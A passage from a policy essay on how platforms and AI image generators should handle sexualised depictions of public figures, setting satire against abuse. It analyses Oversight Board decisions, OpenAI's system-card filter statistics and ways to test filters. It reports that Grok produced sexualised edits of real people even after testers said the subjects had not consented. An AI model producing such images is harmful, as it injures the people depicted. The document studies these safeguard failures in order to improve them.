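Meta's bullying and harassment standard bans "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" of anyone, public figures included. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) applied the ban to two AI pictures. One was a nude of an Indian public figure, seen from behind with her face visible, on an Instagram account that posted only AI-made or manipulated pictures of Indian women. A user reported it as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it, and then closed the appeal. Meta removed the picture only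 after the Board took up the case. The other picture, from a Facebook group for AI creations, showed an American public figure naked while someone groped her. Software removed it because Meta had already stored a copy in a bank of forbidden images. The user who posted it appealed, saying the aim was to entertain people.

The Board decided on 25 July 2024 that both pictures should be removed, but it criticised the wording of the rule. Meta told the Board that "derogatory sexualized photoshop" meant manipulated images sexualised in ways the target probably would not want and would therefore find derogatory. The Board replied that "non-consensual" would be clearer than "derogatory", and that "photoshop" was too narrow now that people can make such images with image generators. It wanted Meta to move the rule from the bullying standard to the one on sexual exploitation, because people post such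 pictures for many reasons besides bullying, such as building an audience or advertising pornographic sites.

The proposed wording has a drawback for satire. A rule against "non-consensual" sexualised images spares moderators from judging how insulting a picture is, a judgment that worried the Supreme Court in *Falwell*. But no politician consents to a hostile caricature, so whether the rule bans one depends entirely on whether it counts as "sexualised". Meta's rule also covers drawings, so the Strauss pigs break it under either wording.

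The Board also rejected labels as a remedy, because the harm comes from people sharing and seeing the pictures, not only from being deceived by them. It suggested that Meta treat signs that a nude is AI-made as evidence that the person had not consented. A hashtag like "AI-generated" on a nude would then count against whoever posted it, whereas the words "ad parody" helped the magazine in *Falwell*. For realistic nudes the Board has the better argument, since a woman who had posed for a picture would not need a generator, though a few people do make AI nudes of themselves.

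Neither picture could seriously be considered satire. Meta said they had minimal creative value and inferred from the hashtags and captions that the "intent was sexual rather than artistic".

A case about satire arrived within weeks. In August 2024 a Facebook user put the faces of Kamala Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz, on the poster for the 1994 comedy *Dumb and Dumber*, which shows the two heroes grabbing each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the image under the "photoshop" rule and restored it only after the Board asked about it. The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) describes the poster as a commonplace satirical image, "instantly recognizable as such".

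Meta explained that it restored the poster because pinching a nipple through clothing does not count as sexual activity. This reason had nothing to do with satire. The same reasoning might have kept the poster off Facebook if it had shown the candidates kissing in their underwear, however obvious the joke.

The Oversight Board had raised this problem years earlier. In its "Two Buttons" case, about a meme mocking Turkey's denial of the Armenian genocide, the Board told Meta to ensure it had adequate procedures for assessing satire in context. Meta reported that it had done so, but in 2024 the Board noted that Meta had published nothing to demonstrate it. Satirists therefore had only Meta's assurance about its procedures, and the poster's removal suggests that those procedures did not work well.

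The wording has not changed much since. In 2026 the Oversight Board took up an eight-second video, reportedly AI-made, of a private woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta had left it up because, without a complaint from the woman herself, it had no sign that she was a real person. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, the Board ordered the video removed, found that AI impersonation of this kind is non-consensual by default, and repeated its request to replace the terms "derogatory" and "photoshop".

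That decision also shows how Meta defines its terms. Nearly nude means, roughly, that genitals, buttocks or female nipples are partly visible, or covered only by an object, a digital overlay or another body. Lingerie also counts, but only under the sexual exploitation standard, which generally also requires a private setting. A sexually suggestive pose means something like spreading the legs or bending over in underwear. An image of a politician standing at a lectern in an ordinary bikini seems to fall outside these definitions, although in 2024 the human rights group Witness told the Board about a deepfake of a Bangladeshi politician in a bikini that could be especially harmful in her country.

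### The six cases under each text

The table treats the *South Park* film as a picture and assumes that nobody in the six cases consented. "Unclear" means the wording doesn't decide the case. The last row applies the five-step scale and the four questions from the previous sections.

| Text | Naked emperor | *South Park* film | Reflecting Pool | Politician in a bikini | Two leaders | Classmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
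| OpenAI | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| SpaceXSI | Forbidden if read literally | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Meta | Depends on what hides his groin | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| *Falwell* | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected unless believed | Protected unless believed | Does not apply |
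| European Court of Human Rights | Probably protected | Unclear | Probably protected | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not protected |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, crime | Lawful | Probably lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Probably criminal if published | Criminal if published |
| English creation offence | Lawful | Criminal unless excused | Probably lawful | Unclear | Criminal unless excused | Criminal |
| Five steps and four questions | Allowed | Allowed with the episode, otherwise a drawing | Allowed | Refused | Drawing only | Refused |

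The classmate case is the only one in which no company and no court would side with the maker. The companies' policies are unclear only in cases that involve politicians and little or no sex, where a satirist most needs to know the answer in advance. A user can't tell from OpenAI's or SpaceXSI's policy whether either company would allow the Reflecting Pool picture, which xAI itself cited in court as an example of valuable speech.

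A definition can have odd results, such as different outcomes for two drawings of the emperor that make the same joke. Under Meta's terms, a drawing cropped at the belly is probably fine. If a minister's body hides the emperor's groin instead, the emperor counts as nearly nude, and a moderator could remove the drawing as "sexualized".

All three companies' policies forbid the *South Park* film, the best-known piece of nude political satire of recent years, although American law protects it. An exception for comment on public conduct would allow the film and perhaps change very few other results.

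### Bans, factors and decided cases

To write the missing exception, a company can keep a flat ban and list what falls outside it, give reviewers factors to weigh, or publish decided cases and tell reviewers to follow them.

Flat bans are quick to apply, and two reviewers will usually reach the same result. A user can't win an exception by calling an image satire. These strengths matter most where the answer doesn't depend on context, as with sexual pictures of children. But the wording of a ban never quite matches the harm. X's rule on revealing clothing, for example, covered Musk's joke about himself.

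Factors deal better with context. A reviewer using the European Court's list from the Princess Caroline case could see why the *Dumb and Dumber* poster differs from a fake nude of the same candidate. But nobody knows how much weight each factor carries. A reviewer who dislikes the result can find a factor to change it, and a user whose request is refused learns only that the factors weighed against it. Putting the factors in a fixed order, as the four questions do, gives reviewers less freedom to choose the result.

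A moderator who has read precedents that allow the emperor but not the two leaders will understand "needed for the point" better than one who has read only a definition. After a case about protests in Russia, the Oversight Board similarly asked Meta to add examples of posts that do and do not break its bullying standard. Meta assessed whether this was feasible and declined. It may have feared that people would copy the permitted examples and stop just short of the forbidden ones. A company also can't publish abusive pictures as examples, but it can describe them in a sentence, as judges do.

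Meta keeps a bank of images that its reviewers have found to break its rules, and software automatically removes identical copies. This spares the person shown from having to report each copy. But the bank doesn't record why an image was banned, so it can't help reviewers judge a new one, and one wrong entry could remove thousands of copies of the same piece of satire. Someone also has to add each image to the bank. Meta added the image of the American woman because of press reports, but it didn't add the image of the Indian woman until the Board asked why it was missing.

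The choice of form matters more now that models apply the rules. OpenAI screens its finished pictures with a model trained to reason about its content policies, so a vague word in the policy becomes a vague instruction to the classifier. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how OpenAI uses all of these forms in the rules for its models' own behaviour. Some hard rules have no exceptions, while defaults apply until a user or developer changes them. For unclear cases, OpenAI provides lists of considerations and a small number of worked examples, which usually pair a good answer with a bad one on a question near the boundary. OpenAI compares the result to a constitution and its case law, since no constitution can anticipate every dispute.

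OpenAI thinks even a very intelligent model would need more detailed rules than "be helpful and safe", for two reasons that apply well to satire. First, a model sees only the current conversation and rarely knows the user's situation or what will happen to the picture. Second, intelligence doesn't settle disputes about values. A model that understood every cartoon perfectly would still need someone to tell it how much a senator must tolerate, and the public can dispute that answer only if it is written down.

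It is unclear whether precedents improve a model's judgement of sexual satire. Explaining meme formats to Gemini didn't help it, and a model trained to treat "naked emperor" as an approved case might approve a photorealistic nude of a minister because the user added a crown.

Pairs of cases that differ in one fact should reduce this risk, because they show which fact matters:

- A realistic politician in a bikini at a lectern, and the same politician on the sand the week after she proposed a dress code for beaches.
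- Two leaders in a drawn bed, and the same bed in a photorealistic picture with the sex shown.
- The last shot of the *South Park* film alone, and the film inside its episode.
- The emperor as a newspaper cartoon, and the emperor with a photographic body.

In the first pair, the first picture is forbidden and the second is allowed, while the order is reversed in the second pair. A model or a new reviewer has to understand why to judge both pairs correctly.

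A sensible policy would therefore ban all sexual images of children and of private people who have not consented, because context rarely changes the answer in those cases. It would apply the four questions only to realistic undressed pictures of adult public figures, and publish pairs of decided cases to settle what the questions mean.

### Refusing more than the law forbids

Such a policy would still refuse pictures that are lawful in many places, such as one of the politician in a bikini. A private company is allowed to do that, because free-speech rights bind governments and users have no general right to make a company generate an image.

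Companies have good reasons to use that freedom. A company whose generator produces a fake nude has made the image itself, and it can refuse before anyone is hurt, whereas laws that punish publication apply only afterwards. Those laws also depend on facts that a court can take months to establish, such as whether the user intended harm or honestly believed that the person had consented. A company that applied the statute element by element would have to guess at most of them. A refusal by one company also harms a satirist less than a conviction would, because the satirist can still draw the picture, edit it by hand or use another generator.

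The case against such refusals starts with how few companies there are. A cartoonist turned down by one newspaper can try another with different politics, but if the main generators all refuse the same category, most people who can't draw have no way to make those images. The Future of Free Speech, a research group, therefore studies how generative AI affects expression in the private sphere as well as the public one, and is writing guidelines for both companies and policymakers. Courts must also explain why they limit someone's speech, and their decisions can be appealed. OpenAI offers appeals, but no outside judge hears them.

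Companies also have reasons to please the people satirists mock. In the week that X restricted Grok, the US Defense Department announced that it would start using Grok in its military systems, as SiliconANGLE noted. Nobody has shown that the deal affected a moderation decision. But a company that wants government contracts could easily use a broad ban on portraying people "in a false light" to refuse pictures of a particular president without admitting why.

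Jang's argument about the jokes that never get made is strong for clothed pictures but much weaker for photorealistic nudity, because a drawing preserves most of the joke.

A company that goes further than the law should restrict kinds of pictures rather than named people. A ban on photorealistic nudes covers the president and his opponents alike, and anyone can see whether the company applies it to both. The public can't check an opt-out list this way because it never finds out who is on it.

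## Enforcing the rule and measuring its errors

A court judges one picture after someone has published it, using evidence about who made it, who saw it and what the maker wanted. This can take years. Hennie le Roux made his montage of the deputy principal in 2006, and South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled on it in 2011. An image generator has to decide in a few seconds without that evidence. Nobody at the company knows whether the user will delete the picture, print it in a student newspaper or send it to the employer of the person shown.

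This change barely affects some of the courts' questions, because the picture itself contains the answers. A model can judge whether a picture shows an identifiable person, whether that person looks like a child, which parts of the body are bare and whether the result could pass for a photograph. The company is better informed on these questions than many judges, because it has the photograph the user uploaded and can compare it with the result.

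Courts can consider what happened after an image was published. The European judges considered how many people had seen the Elvas cartoons and that Telo de Abreu had taken them down. Prosecutors under the TAKE IT DOWN Act must prove that the publisher intended or caused harm. A company that judges an image before release can't ask these questions, because the image hasn't spread or hurt anyone yet. It has to rely instead on an assumption about a whole class of images, for example that a realistic nude of a private person will hurt that person.

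Consent still matters, but a company has to ask for proof of it before making anything, whereas a judge asks whether the person agreed. The company mostly can't see the maker's intention, but a policy can work without that information.

A company that runs an image generator can only partly judge whether a picture comments on public conduct. The judges in the Mühl case knew about the painter's quarrel with the Freedom Party, and the judges in the Elvas case read the blog posts around the cartoons. A newly generated picture has not yet been published alongside any text. The company can compare the picture's contents with the news, so satirists who want an exception have to make their point in the picture itself.

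American judges almost never allow prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before publication. An AI company's refusals also come before publication, in large numbers and without a hearing. They are tolerable mainly because a refusal is much milder than a fine or a conviction. That justification is weaker when the company also suspends the user's account or reports the user to the police, so those steps should require much stronger evidence than a refusal does.

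### One request through the checks

Suppose a minister has proposed a dress code for public beaches. A student uploads a press photograph of her and asks for a realistic picture of her standing on the sand in a bikini, reading her rules from a scroll. A policy built on the four questions should allow this. OpenAI's rules would not, because the minister hasn't consented to the edit. But the checks OpenAI built around ChatGPT Images 2.5, its September 2026 image generator, are a useful guide to how another company could handle the request.

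The input filter runs first. A language model reads the student's words, which look much like any request to undress a woman, and a safety model examines the photograph, an ordinary press picture. Neither input shows much alone, so OpenAI also analyses them together to find malicious edits, a check it did not list for the previous version. Together they show that the student is asking to undress a real woman in the image. If she were a private person, the company could refuse at this point, before generating an image. Since she holds office, the filter should record these facts and let the request continue.

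The image model may then refuse or change the request. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. In this mode, the model reasons and can search the web before it draws. The student might receive a picture of the minister in a long beach robe, which would be safe but would spoil the joke, so the system should at least tell the student what it changed.

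The output classifier matters even when the request was acceptable, because generators add things users didn't request, as Jess Asato says Grok did in its video of her. The classifier should look for a sexualised pose and for less clothing than the student requested. It should also check that the words on the scroll are legible, because without them the picture only shows a minister in a bikini.

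The last step is review. A classifier that reads the policy and has access to the news can identify the conduct that the picture mocks, and a person then decides whether the bikini is needed to mock it. This could take minutes or hours, and the company can offer a drawn version in the meantime.

### What OpenAI's system cards report

A system card describes a developer's safety tests of a model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) is unusually informative because it gives separate results for the check on the request and the checks on pictures. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures of all kinds, from violence to sex. A grader model judged each resulting picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus of those judgments. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

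| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these caught by the check on the request | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by the check on images | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by at least one of the two | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures that neither caught | 27 | 58 |

OpenAI reports that about 99% of attempts ended safely in both modes. In thinking mode the model produces far fewer forbidden pictures, but the filters miss one in eight of them, compared with one in 25 in standard mode. This is probably because the model has already turned the obvious requests into safe pictures, leaving the filters with the subtle ones. A company that improves its model should therefore expect its filters to look worse, and it can't judge the model or the filters from the overall figure.

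Two checks together also catch fewer forbidden pictures than their separate scores suggest. If their errors in standard mode were independent, about 2.9% of the forbidden pictures, or 20 of the 685, would get past both. The actual number was 27, because some pictures are hard for both. The grader is also a model, so any forbidden picture that both the grader and the filters misclassify isn't counted as a miss.

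OpenAI ran a similar test on ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September and reported results by subject. It found that 0.52% of sexual prompts ended with a forbidden picture that the checks would have let through, compared with 1.04% for a sister model and 2.07% for Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that none of these differences is statistically significant. The percentages fit a set of just 193 sexual prompts, with one, two and four such pictures respectively. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 2.9%.

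Only 10.4% of the sexual prompts led the newest model to produce a safe picture, compared with 87.7% of the prompts about hate. The checks stopped nearly all the rest of the sexual prompts, so OpenAI depends almost entirely on its filters to block sexual pictures.

The September test can't measure wrongful blocks, because every prompt in it was an attempt to get something forbidden. A system that refused every request would score perfectly. OpenAI let through 1.64% of the prompts in its "other" category, which includes religious satire, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of those were satire or whether the satire should have been forbidden.

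The scores aren't comparable across tests either. About 0.9% of all attempts on standard Images 2.0 got through in the April test and 1.64% in the September test, presumably because OpenAI had changed its prompts. Neither figure describes ordinary use. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the total at 4 billion pictures a week. If one in a million of those were abuse that got through, that would be 4,000 a week.

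When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2, it restricted uploads of images containing a photorealistic person and uploads of any video, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. This avoided part of the problem, because such a limit is much easier to enforce than a rule about consent or satire. The software only has to detect a realistic person in the picture, so it blocks the student's beach picture as well as the classmate's nude.

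### Errors that an average hides

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for sexual abuse images of children and reported how well it worked for different groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed. The cause is unknown, and other developers don't publish comparable figures, so their classifiers may be better or worse.

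The classifier detects a different kind of image from those a satire exception concerns, but the lesson applies here too. If one group made up a tenth of the victims, a filter that caught 61% of the abusive requests targeting that group and nearly 99% of the rest would catch 95% overall. A company could truthfully publish only the 95% figure, even though the women in that group had far less protection than anyone else.

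The same release shows why one company's false-alarm rate is of little use to another. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the new classifier to flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same amount of abuse, which makes each flag about twice as likely to be right. Reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, another early partner, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These measures differ, but even the same measure would vary between companies, because a flag is more often right where abuse is more common.

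### Models that read a written policy

An ordinary classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled examples, so a company that changes the rule has to label new examples and retrain the classifier. A policy-reading classifier instead takes the rule as text. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models for anyone to download, under the name gpt-oss-safeguard. The user supplies a policy and some content, and the model returns a decision with its reasoning, which a moderator can check. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subtle subjects, for risks with few labelled examples, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed, all of which apply to a satire exception.

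OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, according to CometAPI's *GPT-OSS-Safeguard*, an article from a company that sells access to AI models. GPT-5 scored 43.2%, and the general models that OpenAI adapted to make the classifiers scored about 32%.

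A model can score below half on such a test and still be right about each policy most of the time. If a test used five policies, a model that was right on each of them 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. Still, 86% would be poor for a filter on millions of requests. TechInformed, a technology news site, notes that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better than reasoning models on some complex risks, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. The reasoning models also classify text, while the monitor that OpenAI uses in its own image generators can read pictures. Newer models are surely better, but a company still has good reason to run a fast classifier that uses little computing power on every request, and a reasoning model only on the requests it flags.

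Legal definitions are harder for models to apply than most company rules because they depend on facts outside the content. Germany, for example, punishes people who incite hatred against ethnic or religious groups, but only if they do it in a way that could disturb the public peace. A model can usually tell from a post which group it attacks and how harshly, but whether the post could disturb the peace depends on who will read it and when. Intimate-image laws also combine the two kinds of question. The TAKE IT DOWN Act lists body parts that a model can look for in a picture, but whether the person consented is a fact outside the picture.

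The number of elements in a rule also affects how much abuse a model misses. The federal crime has seven elements for a forgery of an adult, all of which must be present. Suppose that a model recognises each one correctly 95% of the time and that its errors are independent. It would find all seven in only about 70% of criminal pictures and wrongly clear the other 30%. A long list of elements protects defendants in court, where prosecutors can investigate each one, but in a filter it mostly causes missed abuse. A company rule should have few elements, and the model should be able to answer "can't tell" to any of them, so that a person can review the picture.

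The models in Yonathan Arbel's experiments had the facts of each case in writing, but an image generator rarely gets such a description.

### A worked example

This example uses invented but plausible proportions. A company receives 1,000,000 requests a day involving images of real people. Of these, 2,000 are abusive, 20,000 are satirical and 978,000 are neither. The company's filter catches 95% of the abusive requests, but it also wrongly flags 20% of the satire and 0.5% of the rest. The error rate is higher for satire because satire about politicians' bodies looks much more like abuse than holiday photographs do.

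The filter flags 1,900 abusive requests and misses 100. It also flags 4,000 satirical requests and 4,890 other innocent ones, for a total of 8,890 false alarms. It is right on 99.1% of all requests, but more than four in five of its flags are wrong. Satire makes up 2% of the traffic and 45% of the false alarms.

The company therefore adds a second check for flagged requests, such as a classifier given the policy text. This check keeps 95% of the true flags and clears 80% of the false ones.

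| | Abusive | Satirical | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,000 | 20,000 | 978,000 |
| Flagged by the filter | 1,900 | 4,000 | 4,890 |
| Still blocked after the second reader | 1,805 | 800 | 978 |
| Allowed in the end | 195 | 19,200 | 977,022 |

The second reader correctly clears 3,200 satirical pictures and 3,912 other innocent ones, but it also clears 95 abusive pictures that the filter had caught. Missed abuse nearly doubles, from 100 to 195 pictures a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 95 pictures show. Most people would accept it if they were drawings of ministers, but hardly anyone would if they were realistic nudes of students.

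The company can do better by giving a second reading only to flagged requests that show public figures, since the satire exception doesn't cover private people. Suppose that all the satire shows public figures, that all the other innocent requests show private people, and that 6% of the abusive requests show public figures, which was their share of the Grok images that Bouchaud studied. The second reader then reviews 114 abusive requests and releases about six of them. Missed abuse rises only from 100 to 106, and the company still blocks just 800 satirical pictures.

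The burden falls on private people, whose 4,890 innocent requests all stay blocked, compared with 978 under the broader scheme. These requests include swimwear advertisements and edits of their own photographs. Most of these people could solve the problem by proving consent, which a satirist can't do, so it is better to inconvenience them than satirists.

People couldn't do all of the second reading themselves. At one minute per picture, 10,790 flags a day would take about 180 hours, a full day's work for more than 22 people. The example also assumes that the second reader's mistakes are independent of the filter's, which seems too optimistic given OpenAI's April figures.

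Companies currently have more reason to worry about the sexual abuse imagery they miss than about the satire they wrongly block. In May 2026 SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok, IBTimes UK reported. A satirist whose picture never appears has nobody to sue and usually cannot prove what the company blocked.

### Outside tests of Grok

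After X announced its restrictions on 14 January 2026, journalists tested whether they worked. Reuters ran the most systematic test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They did not ask for full nudity or sexual acts.

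Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests from reporters. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter said he wanted a picture of a shy colleague as an office joke, and Grok made it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

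On 27 and 28 January Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%, down from 82%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, and Reuters couldn't determine whether xAI had changed anything. Only seven of the refusals came with a message describing the request as inappropriate. Other requests failed with a generic error or produced a picture of somebody else.

The method is a good one. The reporters had agreed to appear in the pictures, so the test harmed nobody, and they counted both successes and failures. Grok usually complied even though the reporters falsely told it that the person pictured hadn't consented, so the usual defence, that a generator can't know whether the person agreed, doesn't apply. A simple check of the user's own words would have stopped most of these pictures. But the reporters sent no requests that a good policy should allow, so the test can't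 show whether the rivals distinguish abuse from satire or refuse every edit of this kind. ChatGPT's explanation, that editing someone's image without consent violates ethical and privacy guidelines, suggests that it refuses them all.

In April NBC News found dozens of sexualised images and short videos of real people that users had posted publicly on X in the previous month, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Under Fire*. NCOSE (2026), an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, used the findings to renew its demand that xAI end the practice. X replied that it forbids "nonconsensual explicit deepfakes" and the use of its tools to undress real people.

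In June, WIRED examined hundreds of public links to Grok's own website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real people made without their consent. Some were photorealistic and others looked like animation. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was among the women shown, and some of the videos showed partly clothed women in a giant man's fist. The links disappeared after WIRED asked about them.

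NBC and WIRED showed that abusive pictures still existed, but not how common they were. Neither could count the requests that Grok refused. Grok's website keeps creations private unless users share them and doesn't show when they were made, so some of the pictures may have been older than the latest safeguards. Researchers told WIRED that the filters had apparently reduced the undressing of real people since January, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the filters. These reports are consistent with the dozens of pictures found, but they don't rule out a larger number in private.

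The policy that the previous sections recommend would refuse the realistic animated videos, because they comment on nothing that Ocasio-Cortez has done. But it would allow a cartoon of the same scene, because it permits even sexual drawings of adult public figures. A company that finds this unacceptable could apply the question about public conduct to sexual drawings as well, but it would then have to judge the Strauss pigs and every cartoon like them.

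Canada's privacy commissioner found that xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by releasing the tool without appropriate safeguards, and that it had still not shown that its new safeguards worked. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which can meet it only by testing the safeguards.

### How to test a rule

The clearest way to test whether a rule works as written is to compare the results of two requests that differ in one feature. For example, a tester asks for a cartoon of a shirtless president, then for the same cartoon of the opposition leader. Other pairs can change the sex of the person shown, replace a drawing with a photograph, add a reference to something the politician did, or add the words "this is satire". If the feature matters under the rule, the results should differ. Otherwise, they should match. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent,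 still undresses men* reports a failure that testing such pairs would have caught before release.

Only pairs in which the system treats the two requests differently give evidence of bias, so the tester looks only at those. Suppose the two requests in each of 200 pairs differ only in whether the politician is a man or a woman, and the system treats them alike in 180 pairs. In the other 20, it blocks only the woman's picture 16 times and only the man's four times. If sex made no difference, each of the 20 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time. The company should conclude that sex affects what the system blocks. OpenAI used the same calculation, called McNemar's test, to compare its image generators on the same prompts.

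People also have to decide what the right answers are, and they need to agree with one another. Suppose two raters each judge 200 pictures, and both call half of them abusive. They agree on 170, or 85%. If they had each labeled half the pictures abusive at random, they would be expected to agree on 50%, so they achieved 35 of the 50 percentage points available above chance. This ratio, 0.70, is called Cohen's kappa, and it is close to the agreement that Fontana and colleagues measured among three raters with a related statistic.

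The same 85% would mean much less if abuse were rare. Suppose each rater calls only 20 of the 200 pictures abusive. The raters then agree that five pictures are abusive and disagree on 30. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa falls to about 0.17. An agreement rate of 85% is therefore almost uninformative unless the company also reports how common abuse was in the sample. The company should also look at the disagreements one by one, because they usually show which word in the policy needs a definition.

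A perfect score can also mislead. Suppose a tester sends 300 abusive requests and the system blocks them all. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. The test therefore can't rule out a rate just under 1%, which in the worked example would mean up to 20 abusive pictures a day. After a run with no failures, statisticians estimate the highest plausible rate by dividing three by the number of trials. A company that wants to show a rate below one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

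Even that holds only for requests like the ones in the test. Testing three hundred versions of a bikini request doesn't show how the system handles requests for lingerie, or wording that users try later. Testers should write new requests regularly and keep some of them away from the people who train the system.

Checking pictures that the system has already released avoids this problem, because they come from real users, but it is slow. In the worked example, the filter alone misses 100 abusive requests among the 989,210 it doesn't flag. A reviewer who examined 10,000 of those at random would expect to find one. It is more efficient to sample mostly from pictures that scored just below the cut-off, where misses are most likely, and then correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the total.

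Measuring wrongful blocks requires a separate test set of requests that the policy allows. Old political cartoons are a good source because a tester can describe them as requests without making anything harmful. With 300 such requests, a company could measure a wrongful-block rate of 20% to within about five percentage points. If xAI had run such a test before it sued Minnesota, it could have given the court an estimate of the lawful pictures that HF 1606 would block.

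### Appeals and complaints

Errors that tests miss come to light when somebody objects. A user knows at once when the company refuses a request, but the person shown in an abusive picture may never find out, especially if the user keeps it private. Complaints can help a company correct individual decisions, but if it also uses them to measure error rates, it will see more of its wrongful blocks than of its missed abuse, and may loosen its filter when it should tighten it.

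Satirists need a quick answer because a cartoon about yesterday's vote will matter little next week. A refusal should include the rule and the facts that triggered it, such as "realistic, partly naked, real person", so that an honest user knows what to change. Because the policy is public, this reveals little that a dishonest user couldn't already find. A reviewer who took no part in the refusal should then answer the four questions in writing.

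People could review appeals without much help from models. In the worked example, the company blocks 3,583 requests a day after the second reader. If users appealed a tenth of those blocks, reviewers would have about 360 cases a day, which would take 60 hours of staff time at ten minutes each. Half of the appeals would come from users who had asked for abusive pictures, so the company shouldn't grant appeals automatically.

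Mistakes matter more when the company punishes users. Newsroom America reports that ChatGPT will now interrupt people who try to find sexual abuse material involving children, delete the conversation and pause their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. These penalties are sensible for such searches but would be absurd for a cartoonist who has asked for three drawings of a naked emperor, so the system that counts violations should ignore refusals under the satire rule until a person has confirmed them.

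The person shown needs a separate way to complain that doesn't require an account with the company. She should be able to send a link or the original photograph instead of uploading the abusive picture again. Reviewers should first check that she is the person in the picture, since anyone could otherwise use the complaint form to remove pictures of a rival. If she is a private person and hasn't consented, the company should remove the picture, block identical copies and refuse further edits of the same photograph. It should also keep a record of the request that produced the picture for the police or her lawyers, because it is often the only party that knows who made it.

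Complaints from politicians need more thought. The 48-hour deadline in the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to intimate pictures, and a company should meet it when a realistic nude makes no satirical point. When a politician complains about a drawing that shows them as a naked emperor, the reviewer should apply the same rule as in a user's appeal and give the person who posted it a chance to reply. Otherwise, politicians could use the complaint form to remove satire that the policy allows.

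Each decision that a reviewer reverses is also a new test case. The company can write a second request that differs from the original only in the fact that decided the appeal, add both to its tests, and check whether the next version of the system gets them right.
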